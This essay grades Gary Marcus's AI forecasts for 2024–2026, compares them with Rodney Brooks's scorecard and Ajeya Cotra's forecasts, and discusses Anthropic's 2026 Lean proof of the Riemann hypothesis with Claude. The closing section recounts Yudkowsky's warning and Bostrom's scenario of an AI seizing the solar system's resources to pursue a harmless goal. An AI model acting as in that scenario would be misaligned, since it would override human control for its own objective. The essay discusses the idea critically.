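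By January 2025 Marcus was describing a "GPT-5 level" model as a huge leap "across the board", and he thought models like o1 were only slightly better than GPT-4 in many areas. That standard would exclude the reasoning models, but he wrote this after OpenAI had announced o3, so it is weak evidence of what he meant in March 2024.

Marcus's asterisk for o3 was reasonable. One reader noted that the o3 OpenAI released was a different model from the one it had announced, so outsiders knew the 2024 version only from its test scores. But customers could already use o1 and o1-pro in December, and Marcus gave no asterisk for those.

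### What forecasters expected of GPT-5

Marcus also said his predictions had been risky, because "practically everybody thought GPT-5 was imminent". Habryka did not believe anyone in late 2023 had expected GPT-5 within a few months. Several readers looked up or recalled what forecasters had said at the time.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| During 2023 | Never more than a 13% chance of GPT-5 in 2023 |
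| December 2023 | 62% chance of GPT-5 before 2025 |
| January 2024 | 76% chance of GPT-5 before 2025, and on another forecast a median date of September 2024 |
| May 2024 | Median date of December 2024 |

These figures support Habryka about late 2023 but Marcus about the period just before his list. In January 2024 forecasters thought GPT-5 would probably arrive that year, and Marcus predicted that it would not or would disappoint. "Practically everybody" and "imminent" are still exaggerations, since 76% leaves plenty of doubt and September was eight months away.

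Forecasters became more sceptical as the year went on. On *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?*, a prediction market, the chance of a release before January 2025 had fallen to 23% at some point before October. OpenAI finally announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to the Metaculus question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?*

Habryka argued that the end of 2024 would have been early for GPT-5 by past standards. GPT-2 came out 8 months after GPT-1, GPT-3 15 months after that, and GPT-4 34 months later. GPT-5 took almost 29 months. Someone who ignored the forecasts and looked only at these gaps would probably have agreed with Marcus about the date.

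Marcus had also made his prediction safer by adding "or disappointing GPT-5". At the January odds, a prediction of no GPT-5 in 2024 had a 24% chance of coming true. Assuming, for illustration, that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of disappointing people if it arrived that year, the extra words added 38 percentage points, raising his chance of being right to 62%.

Marcus did not say who would decide whether GPT-5 was disappointing. In April he wrote that he had always suspected GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, so he might have counted a model with a different name as the disappointment. When GPT-5 arrived, he reported that a huge number of people saw it as a major letdown. That fits the half of his prediction about a disappointing GPT-5, but it happened a year too late to count.

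Marcus deserves credit for being right about GPT-5 when most forecasters were wrong. But he also predicted no massive advance, and the reasoning models are good evidence against that. Half a point seems fairer than the full point Marcus gave himself or the zero Habryka gave him.

### What "modest" applied to

Habryka took "modest lasting corporate adoption" to mean that adoption would be both modest and lasting. He called this extremely false, writing that every corporation in the world was trying to put AI into its products.

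The phrase can also mean that only a modest amount of adoption would last. If 80 out of 100 companies try AI and 15 still use it three years later, lasting adoption is modest even though initial adoption was widespread. Marcus's reply fits this reading, since he argued that many companies had tried AI but "proofs of concept are not adoption".

Habryka accepted that Marcus had a better case on this reading, but still thought the case was weak. He added that nobody could tell after one year whether adoption would last. The same problem affects Marcus's grade, because he marked the prediction right just after the year ended.

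In his own review, Marcus wrote that adoption was "far more limited than most people expected". This differs from his original prediction, which did not mention expectations. Adoption can grow very fast and still fall short of what people expected.

One reader answered with three surveys of companies and law firms, which found that AI use was growing by 38% to 78% a year. In a fourth survey, the average number of AI uses that companies had put into production doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. This is better evidence against Marcus because it excludes trials. But growth rates do not show how common AI use is. If the share of companies using AI rises from 5% to 9%, it has grown by 80%, but 91% of companies still do not use it.

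On the day he published the list, Marcus acknowledged "insanely fast consumer adoption". He had therefore deliberately limited his prediction to companies, so ChatGPT's popularity with the public does not count against it.

### Whose profits counted

The dispute over profits was mostly about Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies use. Habryka counted Nvidia's profits and pointed out that they exceeded the combined operating costs of OpenAI and Anthropic. He also argued that the leading AI companies looked unprofitable only because they were investing so heavily.

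Marcus left chipmakers out of his review and accused Habryka of inventing his own definition. The list doesn't mention chipmakers, but its wording supports Marcus. He predicted that profits would be "split 7-10 ways", the same range he gave for the number of models, so he very probably meant the companies that make the models. In November 2024, before he graded the list, he wrote in *CONFIRMED* that profits would be elusive "given the cost of chips", which makes sense only if chips are an expense for the companies he had in mind. A reader who disagreed with Marcus on other points agreed with him about chipmakers.

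Even on Marcus's definition, only half of the prediction came true. He reported that most of the companies had lost money, so profits were modest, but those companies had no profits to split. Habryka also thought that fewer than seven companies had a significant share.

If each of the three disputed predictions gets half a point and Habryka's other grades stay the same, the total is 4.65 out of 7. That is close to the upper end of what Habryka considered arguable, and well below Marcus's own score.

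### Models, prices and moats

The other disagreements were smaller. Habryka used a list from the research group Epoch AI to count models that had taken about as much computing power to train as GPT-4. He found more than 20 released in 2024, from over ten companies. In his year-end review Marcus wrote only that there were "many such models now".

When Habryka held him to the range, Marcus conceded that 7–10 was an underestimate. He said that only about two GPT-4-level models existed when he made the prediction, and that the prediction had surprised people. But in his April essay, about a month after posting the list, he had counted five to seven recent models on a par with GPT-4. One reader said that people in Habryka's circle had expected dozens since mid-2023, based on how many chips Nvidia planned to make. The reader added that Marcus would have won the point if he had written "7+".

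Marcus's prediction is more accurate if he meant companies instead of models, although he did not say so. lhl marked it right and named suitable models from nine companies besides OpenAI, for a total of ten companies.

Habryka accepted that there had been price wars, though he had expected fiercer ones. lhl gave the prediction half a point. A million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, cost $37.50 with GPT-4 at its launch and $4.40 with GPT-4o by the end of 2024. But OpenAI charged $26.25 for the preview version of o1, and lhl thought that prices elsewhere had fallen too steadily to call it a war. In July, Willison (2024) shared an observation that the best models were converging on GPT-4's abilities and competing on speed and price, which is close to what Marcus predicted.

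On Marcus's prediction about moats, Habryka took off a fifth of a point because the same companies had stayed in the lead for years. lhl gave half a point, arguing that money, distribution and computing power still protect the leaders. At the end of the year Marcus wrote that OpenAI lacked a clear "technical moat", a claim that is narrower than his prediction and easier to defend. That December, Willison posted a passage that also said the field had no technical moat.

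### The forecast of a crash

A score also depends on which predictions are counted. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* (August 2024), Marcus cited his seven predictions as a reason to trust him and wrote that all seven had "held firm". He then made a much bolder forecast that the AI bubble would collapse financially within "days or weeks", and probably before the end of the year.

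It did not, and OpenAI soon raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion. In his year-end review Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". But his only example was that he had not been sure OpenAI would get another big funding round, which is much milder than what he had written in August. He also gave himself only partial credit for predicting that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment. Neither forecast was among the seven, so neither affected his perfect score.

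### Advice on writing predictions

Marcus called Habryka's critique "incredibly uncharitable" and said that anyone could pick apart almost any list of predictions in the same way. He offered to respond in more detail to a balanced review of his predictions going back to 1998.

Several readers thought the main problem was the wording of the predictions. One advised Marcus to use numbers where he could, borrow Metaculus questions that already had resolution criteria, and link short posts to a fuller explanation. Another suggested that he and someone from Habryka's circle write predictions for mid-2026 together and clear up ambiguities beforehand.

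*Grading my 2024 AI predictions*, by another forecaster, covers more specific predictions than Marcus's. One was that a music-generating app would reach a million users by July 2024, and another was that people would be unable to leave AI browser assistants unsupervised for more than 30 seconds. The forecaster also had a category for unclear results, which would have suited Marcus's prediction about lasting adoption.

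The reader who recommended numbers also rewrote the prediction about GPT-5. In the new version, no company would release a model in 2024 whose larger-scale training on text made it as big an improvement on GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. The reader thought this would have been fairly clearly correct. It would also have been much less daring, because the reader's acquaintances had mostly expected the same thing.

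## The yearly lists for 2025 and 2026, compared with Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Marcus's list for 2024 fitted into one tweet, and its wording caused much of the dispute over his score. He wrote his 2025 list more carefully. It had 25 predictions, mostly in full sentences, sorted by high, medium or low confidence. He also specified that his prediction of modest profits applied to companies that build models and not to chipmakers. Habryka later disputed that point for the 2024 list.

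### The 25 predictions for 2025

Marcus had high confidence in 17 predictions:

- There would be no AGI, and no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.
- Generative AI would still be unreliable, make things up and reason badly at times.
- AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, would attract endless hype but be far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses.
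- Nobody would release a humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the robot in *The Jetsons*.
- Driverless cars would operate in a modest number of cities. AI would replace few if any radiologists, and less than 10% of the workforce.
- AI models would make little or no profit, OpenAI would keep showing products long before they were widely available, and power consumption would rise.
- The US would do little to regulate generative AI, AI safety institutes would have little legal authority, and copyright lawsuits would continue.
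- Three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI announced o3 would hold.

The last item is only partly a forecast for 2025. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, written the day after the announcement, Marcus reported that the demonstration had amazed people and that the public could not yet try the model, so two of the item's three predictions had come true before the year began. The third was about whether o3 would be reliable outside areas such as mathematics and coding.

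Marcus made six predictions with medium confidence. He expected that no company would gain much of a technical moat, few companies would adopt o3 widely, and corporate adoption of AI in general would stay tentative. He also predicted that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would still get physics wrong, that neurosymbolic AI would become much more prominent, and that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall.

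He had low confidence in the other two: that generative AI might play an important part in a large cyberattack, and that there could still be no "GPT-5 level" model "as judged by community consensus".

### A score of 16 out of 17

When he published his list for 2026, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct but did not name the one he got wrong. This makes his count hard to check, especially as some items contain more than one claim. The item on US regulation, for example, also predicted that much of the world would increasingly look to Europe for guidance.

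He gave no score for the other eight, but he commented on four of them:

- He wrote that nobody had much of a technical moat and that OpenAI had lost a lot of its lead, which supports his prediction.
- He called GPT-5 underwhelming. Many other people were disappointed too, so this prediction also seems right.
- He described neurosymbolic AI as "starting to rise", which is weaker than becoming much more prominent.
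- He wrote that valuations might go up before they fell, so the fall he had thought possible in 2025 had apparently not begun.

The remaining four are hard to grade because Marcus did not define terms such as "wide scale" or "tentative". Three of the eight say only that something "could" or "may well" happen, so strictly speaking no outcome could prove them wrong.

Counting only Marcus's high-confidence predictions helped his record by excluding his doubts about valuations, but also hurt it by excluding his prediction about GPT-5, which was more informative than most of the high-confidence ones.

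### Safe predictions and risky ones

Nine of the 17 high-confidence predictions are that something will "continue". Such predictions have some value, but they are usually safer than predictions of change. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review run by investors, makes the same point about its own forecasts: predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing".

A forecast of no change is more useful when others expect a large change. The table grades six of Marcus's predictions with this in mind. The evidence comes mainly from Marcus's own review, Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, and Brooks's (2026) *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

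| Prediction for 2025 | What happened | Grade | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents far from reliable | They fell well short of the companies' forecasts, except in coding | Mostly right | High, because AI companies expected a breakthrough |
| No AGI | No system came close to doing all ten tasks in the Brundage bet | Right | Fairly low, though Musk had predicted otherwise |
| Modest profits or none | Few AI companies besides Nvidia made a profit | Right | Fairly low |
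| Driverless cars in a modest number of cities | Waymo, the largest US service, grew from three cities to five | Right | Low, because Waymo had planned to add only two |
| No humanoid robot like Rosie | Humanoid robots had not shown that they could do practical work | Right | Very low |
| Less than 10% of the workforce replaced | Agents were not ready to take over major parts of people's jobs | Right | Almost none |

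The prediction about agents deserves the most credit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produced. His chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said ChatGPT would start doing things like filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

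But agents had become very good at programming. Marcus had made an exception for "very narrow use cases", but programming is a large industry, so "mostly right" seems fairer than full marks. Newport interviewed Marcus for his article on the subject, and Brooks shares many of Marcus's doubts, so neither is a neutral judge.

The prediction about jobs was the safest. In comments on Marcus's list, one reader pointed out that losing 5% to 10% of jobs in a year would still be massive, and another asked whether 0% would count as less than 10%.

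A third reader jokingly rewrote much of the list as if Marcus were an AI optimist. In this version, AI could replace up to 5% of the workforce, a single system could do up to four of the Brundage tasks, and AGI could arrive as soon as 2026. If an optimist and a sceptic can both accept a prediction, its coming true does not show which of them understands AI better.

### Why "high confidence" cannot be scored

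Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *outcome*)² across their predictions, where *p* is the probability they gave an event and *outcome* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If a forecaster gives an event a 95% chance, the squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025, if it happens and 0.95², or 0.9025, if it does not. If 16 of 17 such forecasts come true, the average is (16 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) ÷ 17, or about 0.055.

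Marcus gave no probabilities, so his score depends on what he meant by "high confidence".

| Probability given to each of the 17 predictions | Brier score with 16 correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.114 |
| 95% | 0.055 |
| 99% | 0.058 |

If Marcus had given his predictions a 70% chance, he would have been much too cautious, since 94% of them came true by his own count. If he had given them 99%, he would have been slightly overconfident, and the single miss would have outweighed his gains on the other 16. He also never said how often he expected his medium-confidence predictions to come true, so readers cannot check whether they came true that often.

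Even a real Brier score of 0.055 would mean little without a comparison. If other forecasters had given a 98% chance to each of the 16 predictions that came true and 60% to the one that failed, they would have scored about 0.022, which is better than Marcus's score even though he got 16 out of 17 right. When he published the list, Marcus said that Metaculus was setting up a page for his predictions. Forecasts that other people made there in advance could provide that comparison.

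### The list for 2026

Marcus offered "six or seven predictions" for 2026, including the following.

| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Correct so far by Marcus's standards, but some researchers disagree |
| Humanoid home robots will be "all demo and very little product" | Correct so far |
| Work on new approaches, such as world models and neurosymbolic AI, will escalate | Too vague to grade |
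| People will see 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble | Probably wrong about the year |
| The backlash against AI will grow, and AI will be an issue in the midterm elections for the first time | Plausible, but Marcus gave no way to measure it |
| Marcus's predictions will be less accurate than in 2025 | Not yet graded |

Marcus was too optimistic when he doubted that many people would publicly disagree with his prediction about AGI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues disputed it in *Nature*, and Musk contradicted it when he forecast superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

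Brooks's evidence on home robots again supports Marcus. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home. The homes in companies' videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Marcus also quoted him as saying that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

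Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his own company makes wheeled robots for warehouses. But the prediction was fairly bold, because the head of one humanoid robot company had said such robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030.

In January, Brooks complained that people who talked about world models all defined them differently, in whatever way suited them. That makes it hard to say how much work on world models has increased.

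Marcus expected people to look back on 2025 as the peak of the bubble, and on the excitement over the software company Oracle that September as "the beginning of the end". AI shares fell sharply, but more than a year later. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) reported on 13 November that over six months Nvidia had fallen 29%, Oracle 35% and the data-centre company CoreWeave 54%. Anthropic had hoped to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion, but Marcus now thought it would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion.

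He took these figures as signs of a bubble bursting. But if valuations were still near their height in 2026, the peak was not in 2025. Marcus admitted that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected, and he had allowed for a further rise before the fall. He partly attributed the drop to a change of leadership at Nvidia and the Democrats' success in the midterms. He had named neither cause in his prediction, although he had expected AI to matter in the election.

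The link he drew between the election and AI shares suggests that investors thought the result would affect the industry, which is not quite the same as voters treating AI as an election issue. Marcus also wrote that President Trump might "eventually" distance himself from AI because of the backlash, but he set no deadline.

He expected his accuracy to fall for what he called "a happy reason". He thought the field had become more open to new ideas, so real progress was more likely. The forecast was also easy to get right. His previous score was 16 out of 17, so one failure on a list of six or seven would lower his success rate. If his other predictions did badly, he could still say that he had expected it.

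### How Brooks grades himself

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review them every year until 2050. They cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He uses three kinds of date:

- NET, or "no earlier than", means that something will not happen before the year given.
- BY means that it will happen by the year given.
- NIML, or "not in my lifetime", means that it will not happen before 2050.

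When a predicted date arrives, Brooks colours it to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He leaves the 2018 predictions and comments unchanged and describes what happened in a separate column, so readers can compare the two.

This is a much better record than Marcus's yearly lists, but NET dates have a weakness. A NET 2032 prediction is wrong only if the event happens before 2032, so it is right even if the event never happens. Of the 18 predictions in Brooks's table on cars, 15 have a NET date and three are NIML. Only one also has a BY date, so almost all of them would have been right if the technology had made no progress.

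Brooks partly makes up for this by admitting when he expected too much, even when his prediction was technically correct. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and remembers people calling him a pessimist. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of sales over the first nine months of 2025, so Brooks called himself "an extreme optimist".

In his January 2026 update, Brooks described his predictions overall as "a little too optimistic". He had hoped to see robots carry parcels from a van into a house, at least in a laboratory, but nobody had demonstrated this. He had also expected companies to be using conversational agents with long-term memory by 2025, but decided that LLMs still lacked the kind of memory he meant.

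Brooks also lists developments he failed to foresee. One is the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he wrote his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He had made no forecast about it. He also says that in 2018 he almost predicted that the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the subject.

Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars, mostly by executives, that he compiled in 2017. By the end of 2025, 18 of the deadlines had passed, and none of the predictions had come true.

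### Two generous marks

Brooks's most debatable success concerns LLMs. In 2018 he predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. He counts LLMs as that next big thing. Their key paper appeared in 2017, but he admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea that LLMs would be what emerged.

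But LLMs are a form of deep learning. Brooks himself writes in the same update that they use these networks, with many more layers. Half credit seems fair, because he was right that something big was coming but wrong that it would go beyond deep learning.

The other case is Waymo's driverless taxis. Brooks had predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. That month he also introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he had predicted for later but are not what people had originally promised.

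Brooks argues that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human help, whereas Waymo's cars can ask remote staff what to do. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that this help mattered. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked streets. Brooks also took about two dozen Waymo rides that year and found that the cars often did not drop him at his house.

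This is the closest Brooks comes to moving the goalposts. He wrote "driverless" in his 2018 table but did not rule out remote help, and he explained the new category only after a service had apparently passed the test. But he was open about the change, and his account of what companies had promised is reasonable. An independent judge might still have scored his prediction as too pessimistic.

In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning*, Brooks relaxed the same rule for another prediction, that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have such services before 2028. He would now count services with remote operators, as long as no safety driver sat in the front. This made the prediction only slightly more likely to fail, because Waymo planned to reach ten cities in 2026 and would have to expand fivefold in 2027. If he also applied the relaxed rule to San Francisco, his 2032 prediction would look much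 worse.

In the same update he graded early seven predictions with dates from 2026 to 2028, leaving 19 open. He marked six of the seven as correct and admitted that he had been too optimistic in the other, which said that suborbital tourist flights would take off more than once a week by 2026. He also plans to follow five newer predictions about the decade to 2036, which are closer to Marcus's in style. One says that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. Brooks accepts that dexterity may improve markedly by then, so he may have trouble persuading others that it is still pathetic.

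### Boosters who grade their own forecasts

Forecasters do not always grade themselves generously. The State of AI Report gave its ten forecasts from 2025 two hits, five partial hits and three misses. For its reports from 2018 to 2024, it counted 31 clear hits in 59 predictions, or 53%. According to *2025 state of ai report and predictions*, the State of AI Report gave itself five out of ten for an earlier set, though the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it could have claimed seven or eight.

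Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI on the blog Planned Obsolescence, makes forecasts that are easier to check. She counts as a booster here because she expects rapid progress, though she also thinks humanity is unprepared for it. In December 2024 she answered a survey about AI in 2025 that covered test scores, dangerous capabilities, revenue and public concern.

Cotra expected too much progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A week after she made her forecast, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on it from about 2% to 24%. She also slightly overestimated public concern about AI.

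Cotra's biggest mistake was underestimating revenue. She forecast that the leading AI companies' annualized revenue (December's revenue multiplied by 12) would rise from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion. It reached about $30.5 billion, and she wrote that she had "completely bombed" this question.

She considered two excuses. One was that the survey's 2024 figure may have been too low, which would make her error smaller. The other was that she had misread the question as asking about revenue for the whole year, which did come to about $17 billion. She rejected the second because she realized she must have made her forecast by multiplying the December figure for 2024.

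AI made less progress on tests than she, a booster, expected, which fits Marcus's scepticism about scaling. But revenue grew far faster than she expected, and Marcus's correct prediction of modest profits does not reflect that growth.

For 2026, Cotra gave ranges as well as central estimates. She put annualized December revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's December poll, up from 1%. She acknowledges that this measure is narrow, but Marcus's prediction about the midterms had no comparable number.

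She gave AI a 10% chance of almost fully automating its own research and development by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of outperforming the best human experts in every field. She also named five tasks AI would probably be able to do by then and five it probably would not, with about 80% confidence in each.

If eight of those ten forecasts come true, Cotra's confidence will have been perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score will be 0.16, worse than the 0.055 Marcus would get if "high confidence" meant 95%. The worse score would not make her a worse forecaster, because she chose questions whose answers were much less certain.

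Among other tasks, she thought AI would probably still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. AI systems have since produced major proofs, including OpenAI's on Yang–Mills theory, so she was very probably too pessimistic about mathematics.

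## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the question of credit

Cotra underestimated AI at mathematics, and so did almost everyone else. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Days earlier, as Häggström noted in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the central forecast on Metaculus was that it would be solved in 2035. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050.

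### What Alpöge and Claude proved

Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis, which concerns how often prime numbers occur, in 1859. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains it in terms of chance. Suppose each whole number *x* has a probability of roughly 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these probabilities estimates how many primes there are up to any number *n*. For one million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 in this case.

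Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, the real part of *s* is 1/2 wherever this function equals zero.

Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. He released about 17.4 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof of this kind, as Torres recounts in *No. 035* (2026). The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, answered all four on 21 November in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

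- *Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis?* Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it.
- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- *Does the code prove that statement?* Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
- *Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?* Several checkers accepted the proof, including some that outsiders wrote in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

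Buzzard published his conditions before Alpöge announced the proof, and the reviewers applied them unchanged, so this dispute had a clearer test than most disputes about AI.

### Who did the work

Alpöge's announcement is the main evidence about how he and Claude divided the work. In lines quoted in Borretti's *Re* (2026), Alpöge says that as a student he secretly planned to work on the problem decades later, and tried to learn every tool it might need. He chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

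*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's example of Claude's contribution. The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a simpler version of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function is zero at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain √*X* steps long for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and said there were tens of such moments.

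By Alpöge's own account, he supplied the strategy and Claude supplied many of the hardest steps. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

Other observers also think Alpöge's part mattered. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Torres notes that the magazine contrasts the proof with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) calls Alpöge perhaps the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage could not tell how much of this was skill and how much was access to better models and more computing power, but guessed that it was some of both.

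Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so his praise of the model is also good advertising, although a mathematician also has reasons to stress his own part. Nobody can now settle the question of credit by testing whether Claude can prove the hypothesis without help, because the proof is public and may enter the training data of future models. Anthropic could help by publishing the full record of the conversations.

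Mathematicians disagree about how to assign credit in such cases. Thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which says that credit and responsibility belong to people, not to automated systems. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author on papers, while OpenAI has signed its recent papers with the company's name. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally combined several roles, including having the idea, writing the text and answering for mistakes. He said an LLM cannot fill all of them. Claude could therefore have had many of the ideas in the proof even if Alpöge alone can take responsibility for it.

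### Marcus's remarks on OpenAI's results

Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of open problems, produced with an unreleased model. The next day, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or the model's design and training. He thought the system could be a real step towards AGI, or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" that would be no use outside mathematics. He said the first report gave readers almost no way to tell which.

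He also wrote, "We know nothing about the failure rate." Three days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gave one. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed results on 372, or about 9%. It claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

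Marcus's complaint about the procedure is stronger. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with a summary of the model's attempts at each. Leech and colleagues objected to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". Without the full attempts, outsiders cannot tell whether the model used Lean to find the proofs or only to check them afterwards. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, so Lean was not essential for checking every result, but OpenAI may still have used it in training.

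### Marcus on the Riemann proof

Marcus (2026) reacted much more warmly to the Riemann proof, calling it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* But he said many people had wrongly assumed AI solved the problem alone. In his view, current AI could not have done so, and the proof depended on months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician.

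This objection predates the proof. The discovery task in Marcus's 2024 bet with Brundage already required "little or no human involvement", so he did not add the condition after AI succeeded.

He then argued that AGI cannot have arrived, because if it had, Alpöge would not have needed to guide the process. This is a poor argument, because his 2022 definition of AGI required human-level resourcefulness and reliability, and almost no human could prove the Riemann hypothesis, with or without guidance. A system could need Alpöge's help with this problem and still meet that definition.

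Marcus's argument about generality is better. Lean can check a proof automatically, but no program can check a business plan or a medical decision in the same way. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods which rely on such checks would help more with mathematics than with other subjects. His list of predictions for 2025 supports this, since one was about whether o3 would be reliable outside areas such as mathematics and coding. But the 2024 prediction only compares mathematics with other subjects. It fits modest success in mathematics as well as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it did not help anyone foresee the proof.

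Marcus does not seem to have foreseen it either. According to Häggström, Marcus accused an OpenAI employee in September 2024 of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. That criticism was a mistaken forecast, not a criterion that Marcus later abandoned, because he was doubting that AI would solve the problem, not promising to accept a solution as proof of general intelligence. Many people who were more optimistic about AI also expected a solution to come much later.

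Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he called an amazing use of "brute force" that did not generalize to much else. The comparison is misleading as a description of Claude, which also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject, while Deep Blue could only play chess. Marcus could still be right that the skill used in the proof does not generalize to much else. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers it possible that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

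Some of Marcus's other criticisms were premature. He called the proof "hardly elegant" and repeated the length given in Alpöge's announcement, 250,000 pages. The next day Alpöge admitted that the number was a joke and that he had made the proof longer than necessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge had also predicted in the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately".

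Marcus also said that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. Alpöge had described several in his announcement, but experts could not make sense of his description. One told Quanta Magazine that it read "like it was written by an insane person".

### A warning sign that people named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the proof. In a post Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the same methods should work for anything a program can test, including improvements to AI itself.

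Some evidence suggests that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as an AI milestone before it was proved. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to an earlier post in which Yudkowsky treated a solution as a dangerous threshold. Häggström cites the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet".

An often-cited older example is weaker evidence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to help. As Williams describes it, the story shows how a harmless goal could lead to disaster. It does not imply that an AI which proves the hypothesis must be dangerous.

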